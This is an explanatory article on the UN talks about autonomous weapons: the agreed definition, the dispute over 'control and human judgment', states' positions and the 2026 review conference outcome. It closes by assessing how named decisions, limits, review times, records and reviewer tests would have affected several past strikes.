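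Before the vote, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated the agreed reading of this definition for the record, according to a UN transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves identified a group of targets, such as a particular formation, that group counts as specific. If they give the system a category and it works out which objects to attack, the system counts as autonomous. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would therefore count as autonomous if it was looking for any propane tank at the station.

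This is close to the line in the American directive, except that the UN definition depends on what a weapon is capable of rather than what it is intended to engage. A Patriot battery would seem to qualify under the UN definition even in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire by itself once someone changes the setting. So would a drone that can look for another lorry after losing the one its pilot marked, even if it never does.

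Sari thinks the first part of the definition may be too broad. The group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final version requires only that they are "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a second system may check it and a third may attack it, and the parts can change from one attack to the next. Under the broader wording, armies might have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

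That breadth could matter for software like Maven and Lavender. The definition probably does not apply as long as a person has to approve each target, because that approval is an intervention. But if an army built a network in which a commander could switch off the approval step and send the software's coordinates straight to a missile, the whole network might be "capable" of acting without intervention, even when people approved every target.

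### "Human judgment and control", or "control and human judgment"

The group had been using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which more than 70 states had backed in some form in March. In the last week of talks, Robert in den Bosch proposed changing it to "control and human judgment". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows why delegates cared about the order.

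Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain agreed, and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law. Norway was sceptical, and said the existing phrase was already a major concession. Pakistan worried that "control" without the word "human" in front of it might come to include a machine controlling itself. Turkey used the new word order when describing the final text, so the change was kept.

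The dispute over whether people must be able to act on their judgment after launch mattered more than the dispute over wording. The table applies three of the proposals to the 2024 Ukrainian test of ten drones.

| Proposal | What it asks of people | The 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft | To determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law | Could pass, if the commander had good reason to expect only enemy soldiers |
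| Norway, building on an Irish text | To make the necessary judgments and be able to give effect to them, including when circumstances change | Would probably fail, because nobody could react to a surrender |
| Israel | To exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as the attack complies with the law | Depends only on whether the attack itself was lawful |

Norway objected that the chair's draft seemed to accept a judgment made before launch as sufficient in every case. It argued that attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess as circumstances change. Israel objected to the same sentence, saying that the law does not require a human determination for each use.

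Pakistan's delegate said the United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. He welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" would require. If it only means acting with care, a diligent commander has done his duty whatever the weapon can do. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. By that distinction, an officer who studies a target file conscientiously may still lack the capacity to stop the strike.

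The ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the elements of a binding treaty three days before the session opened. In the debate, it said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, a less demanding position than its critics often suggest. It insisted that all the draft's measures, such as limits on the type of target, duration and area, be compulsory. It also repeated its call to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, which would have ruled out a petrol station.

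The ICRC pointed out that these measures were already general and set no maximum area or time. A commander could therefore have complied by limiting a drone to a whole district until nightfall. Even so, Israel and Canada did not regard them as obligations. Norway's delegate praised the chair's opening sentence as "quite clever" because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

### The final text and the review conference

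Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and especially to keep a reference to oversight by a "responsible chain of command". United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the vote, records reactions to the resulting report. In den Bosch called it "monumental" and said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but gave states enough to start negotiating.

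Several governments had already limited what the text could mean. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. This would let Russia call almost any arrangement human control, including whatever arrangement it used in Zaporizhzhia.

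The United States also opposed a new binding agreement. Reuters reported in March, in a story carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia both considered existing law sufficient. China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain also wanted a new mandate with broad support. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, had called for turning the text into a binding instrument.

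States made the decision at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it negatively.

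Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, while the Associated Press reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country alone could have blocked a stronger mandate. The convention therefore has an agreed description of autonomous weapons and a general requirement of human judgment, but places no new duty on any army.

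### Which kind of rule would have changed what?

These proposals combine several kinds of rule, and armed forces could adopt any of them without waiting for a treaty. The table shows whether each kind would probably have changed four of the earlier attacks. The entries for Lavender are based on the assumption that the witnesses are right.

| Kind of rule | Patriot, 2 April 2003 | Lavender | Minab | Zaporizhzhia |
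|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person decides on each object | Yes, the launcher would have waited | No, officers approved each name | No, people approved the target | Yes |
| Limits on area, time and target type | No, a missile was a permitted target | Only if homes were off limits | No, the site was fixed | Yes, if only objects military by nature were allowed |
| Minimum review | No, there was too little time | Yes | Yes, if it required recent images | Perhaps, as a review of the station |
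| Required records | Only later attacks | Only later attacks | Only later attacks | Only later attacks |
| Tests of reviewers | Perhaps, by exposing the crews' trust in the software | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, nobody reviewed the object |

#### A named human decision

Singapore's delegate raised the common objection about speed, that a person operating an air-defence system is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant control. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. For a Patriot battery, that may be when a commander chooses automatic mode.

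Jamming is a harder problem because it can cut off the pilot just as the drone finds something. A rule could require the pilot to mark the object before the link fails, as many Ukrainian pilots already do. This would prevent attacks on targets the pilot never saw, but an enemy without such a rule could still make them.

The law may already require something close to this. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not to its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating an autonomous weapon, because the object is still unknown. If he is right, a commander who signs for a launch has completed only part of the verification, and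 either a person or the machine must do the rest. Sari's paper examines how armies divide that work between them. A rule that requires a signature but does not specify what the signer must have judged would not settle how to divide it.

#### Limits on area, time and target type

These limits suit jammed drones best, because software can enforce them without a radio link. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and shuts down after ten minutes cannot get more than 18 kilometres from its launch point, even if it is lost. An area limit is less reliable because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has crossed the boundary.

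Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the text to mention a limit on the number of engagements. Norway described this as a practical way to make a weapon stop until somebody authorises it again. Such a limit would restrain a gun or an armed aircraft that can fire repeatedly, but it would do little about drones that destroy themselves on impact unless it applied to the whole group. It also would not have helped Nathan White, who was killed in the first engagement.

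Commanders can object that an enemy who knows the limits will exploit them, for example by parking lorries beside civilian depots or waiting just outside the permitted area. This is a real disadvantage, especially if the enemy observes no limits of its own. But the limits apply only to weapons that choose their own targets. After someone has examined the site, a commander can still strike a depot with a piloted drone or a missile aimed at a particular tank.

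#### Minimum review

A minimum review time per target is easy to write down and check. An army with thousands of names on its list, as in Gaza, will rightly object that many targets would move before anyone could review them, but it could review the most important ones first. It is also doubtful that an army should bomb a man's family home when nobody has time to investigate him.

A minimum review time guarantees little by itself, because an officer can spend ten minutes on a file that is seven years old. A better rule would require specific evidence, such as an image from the past month and a search for schools and clinics nearby. For a mobile launcher that may drive off in five minutes, the rule could drop the minimum time but still require current evidence, which a drone overhead can supply quickly. Incoming missiles would need an exemption, which should cover only objects in flight towards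 the defended area because commanders would be tempted to stretch it. Even this category can include a friendly aircraft, as the 2003 shootdowns show.

#### Required records

Keeping records doesn't slow an attack, so the objection about speed is weak here. Secrecy is the more serious concern, because the enemy may capture a drone that stores its target list. That is how Ukrainian investigators learned what the drone in Zaporizhzhia was searching for. A jammed drone also can't transmit its data back.

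Armies can meet much of this objection by keeping records at the launch site. Before launch, they can store the software version, the target description, the permitted area, and the name of the person who approved them. The drone itself could carry an encrypted log. If the drone destroys itself, the surviving record will contain the operators' instructions but not the camera footage. This gap is much smaller for decision-support software because it stays on a server, where an army could record which evidence a reviewer opened, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer overruled the software.

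An enemy that keeps no records gains little when its opponent keeps them. The political risk is greater, because records can embarrass the government that holds them. That may explain some of the resistance, but it is also why the records would be useful.

#### Tests of reviewers

As the Arms Control Association describes them, the tests in the Senate draft are tests of systems. An army could also test the people who check a system's output by planting errors in practice lists. It should never do this with a live list, where a missed error could get someone killed.

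A small test can reveal serious weaknesses. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent will find about 14 and one who catches 10 per cent will find about two, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller differences takes a much larger test. To have a good chance of telling a reviewer who catches 70 per cent from one who catches 60 per cent, an army would need to give each of them about 350 planted errors. It would therefore do better to test whole teams, or to compare different ways of presenting the evidence.

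Testing before a war, when the Army could have tested its Patriot crews, avoids taking skilled people away from the fighting, which commanders may object to. They may also object that an exercise cannot reproduce the speed of real operations, but it can use the same number of targets per hour as the campaign plan. If reviewers catch most errors at 20 targets an hour but few at 100, the commander learns how fast the campaign can go before the review stops working. An enemy that skips these tests may strike faster, but it will also waste more weapons on the wrong targets.
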